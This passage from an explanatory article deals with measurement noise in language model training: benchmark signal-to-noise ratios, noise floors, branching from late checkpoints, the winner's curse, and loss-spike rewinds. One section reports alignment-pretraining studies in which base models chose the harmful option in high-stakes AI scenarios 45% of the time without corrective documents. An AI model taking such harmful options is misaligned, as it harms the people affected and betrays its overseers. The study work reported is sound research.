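The signal-to-noise ratio is the first quantity a team should look at when it chooses a benchmark for small trials. Two benchmarks from the paper show why:

| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
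|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.054 | 0.004 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.056 | 0.010 | 5.6 |

If models average 40% on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the best and worst models are about 2.2 points apart on either benchmark, but the standard deviation between checkpoints is 0.16 points on MMLU and 0.40 on CommonsenseQA. If two models truly differ by half a point and the noise is normally distributed, comparing one checkpoint of each would put them in the wrong order about 1% of the time on MMLU and 19% on CommonsenseQA.

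Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variance in how often trials with small models led to the right choice of data, while signal or noise alone explained little. The ratio also changes with model size. From models with 1.5 billion weights to models with 32 billion, it fell from 39.8 to 8.2 for HellaSwag but rose from 2.3 to 10.2 for Minerva MATH, a mathematics benchmark. A benchmark that works well in small trials may therefore be a poor way to judge the full-size model.

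Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, to test whether variation between checkpoints can be used to estimate variation between runs. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variance in the effect of starting weights and 86% of the variance in the effect of data order.

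This is good evidence about which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't give the noise floor of a large run. Two quantities can be almost perfectly correlated when one is always three times the other. A team needs a conversion factor, which it can get from small models:

1. Train a small model several times and measure the standard deviation between runs, say 0.8 points.
2. Measure the standard deviation between the last 20 checkpoints of one of those runs, say 0.5 points. The factor is 1.6.
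3. Measure the same thing in the large run, say 0.3 points, and multiply. The estimated noise floor is about 0.5 points.

The weak point is the assumption that the factor stays the same as models grow, which Heineman and colleagues did not test beyond 1 billion weights. The factor probably also depends on the learning rate. When the learning rate shrinks towards the end of training, late checkpoints become more alike, but differences that arose early on between runs remain. The small and large runs should therefore at least follow the same learning rate schedule.

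All the checkpoints also share one run's history. If the run developed a flaw early, every late checkpoint may have it, and their scores will agree closely. Late checkpoints are more useful for catching a temporary fault. During the second stage of training of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model, one checkpoint scored about 28 points lower than expected on MMLU-Pro and 15 points lower on school mathematics. The training loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the developers tested. A team that tested only the faulty checkpoint would have blamed the recipe.

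### Repeating only the last stages

A third option is to train one base model, freeze it, and repeat only the later stages. The team then has to accept whatever effect chance had on the base model's training.

The team can also branch from a checkpoint late in pretraining, for example by saving the run at 90% and finishing it several times with different data or seeds. Five complete runs take five times as much compute as one, but five branches take only 1.4 times as much (0.9 + 5 × 0.1). The branches are useful for comparing changes to the last 10% because they share the random variation of the first 90%. For the same reason, the spread between them probably understates the noise floor of the whole recipe.

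Branching helps only if a late change can still have a large effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that it can for at least one kind of repair. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents to the training data, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They asked the models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable option and one harmful option. The base model chose the harmful option 45% of the time without the documents and 9% of the time with them. The improvement was about as large on questions for which they had written no documents.

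Tice and colleagues then varied when they added the documents, and found that adding them only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. After post-training, a model trained on the documents throughout chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

Each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, so repeating only the last 10% should take roughly 2,000. The experiment required too much compute to repeat with several seeds, and the published error bars cover only differences in prompt wording. The drop from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point difference between adding the documents early and late easily could be. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that language model training is stable across seeds, but in PolyPythias that stability applied mainly to average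 scores and much less to individual answers.

The effects of a fix made this late still have to last through post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models from 2025. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the good-behaviour documents from Tice and colleagues, one on the same number of documents about AI systems behaving badly, and one on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

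On the multiple-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly.

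With one run per condition, chance could explain the odd reversals and could also hide a modest benefit. The two studies also trained their models differently. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. We don't yet know whether the effect of a larger or different set of documents would last. A team that branches from a late checkpoint should therefore judge each branch after all the remaining training stages, on tests that resemble real use.

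### When a new base model arrives

Freezing the base model only postpones the problem, because the team will eventually replace it. Every repair tested on the old model is then in doubt, since models from separate pretraining runs can fail on different requests even after identical safety training. The measured noise floor, the limits in the release check and settings such as the best step at which to stop fine-tuning are also specific to the old model.

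The team can find out what has changed before it starts improving anything:

1. Apply the old post-training recipe to the new base model without changes, using three to five seeds.
2. Run all the old tests.
3. If a flaw appears with every seed, look for a cause in the new base model or in how the old recipe suits it. If it appears with only some seeds, the repair was probably too weak to work reliably.
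4. Measure the noise floor again from these runs and set new limits for the release check.

If a flaw appears with every seed, the team still won't know whether another pretraining run of the same recipe would have had it. The team has to repair the flaw in the released model either way, so this matters mainly when deciding whether to change the pretraining recipe. In that case, the team can look for the same flaw in several small models trained on the same data, or in a branch from an earlier checkpoint.

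### Choosing among post-trained candidates

Since post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, a team can also train several candidates from one base model and release the best. This works if the candidates differ in quality and the test is precise enough to detect the difference.

Scores on small tests are often unreliable. The scores of the nine models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* varied most on two mathematics competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, where one or two lucky answers can change the ranking. Suppose a team trains eight equally good candidates and gives each such a test once, with a standard deviation of 5 points in the scores. The winner will typically score about 7 points above its true level.

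Because of the winner's curse, the team can't use the score that selected a candidate to estimate its quality. The team should set aside some test items before training, use the rest to choose a candidate, and test only that candidate on the reserved items. With 1,000 reserved items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If the chosen candidate does badly and the team switches to the runner-up, it has used the reserved items for selection and needs new ones to get an unbiased score.

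Choosing a candidate doesn't change the training recipe, so the team has to choose again for the next version. It should also check separately for behaviour that the comparison didn't measure, because the candidate with the best mathematics score may also refuse the fewest dangerous requests.

The developers of K2-Horizon describe a different way to use several post-training runs. For their largest model, they used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions. They then merged the specialists' weights into one model, tested it, and fine-tuned it further to fill the gaps they found. Because the specialists had different tasks, their scores don't show how much five runs of one recipe would vary.

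Readers of any model report need to know how many candidate models the team compared. A score of 85% is more likely to be inflated by chance if the team picked the best of 20 models on the same test than if it trained only one. Without the number of candidates, outside readers can't correct for this selection.

### Restarting a run that goes wrong

During the large run itself, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly (a loss spike), and developers have to decide whether to continue or go back to an earlier step. *COPUS* (2026) recounts two well-known cases. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 spikes during training. Each time, the developers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. Meta's developers lowered the learning rate for OPT before restarting.

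*K2-Horizon* reports that, for the largest model, a program checked the loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and rose above 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the loss rose. Checkpoints were 250 steps apart. In 40 cases the run went back further than the latest checkpoint, by up to 4,217 steps.

At about step 199,555, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. A temporary hardware fault would be unlikely to recur so precisely, so the cause was probably in the run's saved state or in the data that followed. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point without a spike. If the batches were the same the second time, tiny rounding differences had 3,500 steps to grow, which may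 have been enough to avoid the spike. More spikes soon followed, and near step 200,520 the run restarted more than 40 times before a longer rewind got it through.

Skipping the batch may delay the instability without removing its cause. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the experimenters skipped every batch with an unusually high loss and restored an earlier state of the update rule, but the instability returned a little later. They suspect the cause lies more in the weights and the update rule's running averages than in any single batch.

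Some spikes need no treatment. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained a model for biological data, let every spike pass and found practically the same loss on held-out data in checkpoints from before and after. It compared only the loss, though, and benchmark scores can fall sharply while the loss looks normal, as they did for the 3.7B K2-Horizon model.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes restarting the whole job from the previous checkpoint whenever a training machine fails. If the checkpoint is complete, a restart should change the model no more than rounding does.

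Rewinding after a spike is a form of selection, because the developers discard a path that went badly and keep one that went better. In the first phase of pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, 69% of the spikes happened on paths the developers discarded. Someone who repeated the run with the published settings but without the rewinds would follow a different procedure and might get a worse model. To learn from a run like this, another team needs the record of rewinds as well as the settings. The K2-Horizon developers have published their training logs and 380 intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can measure the late-checkpoint noise.
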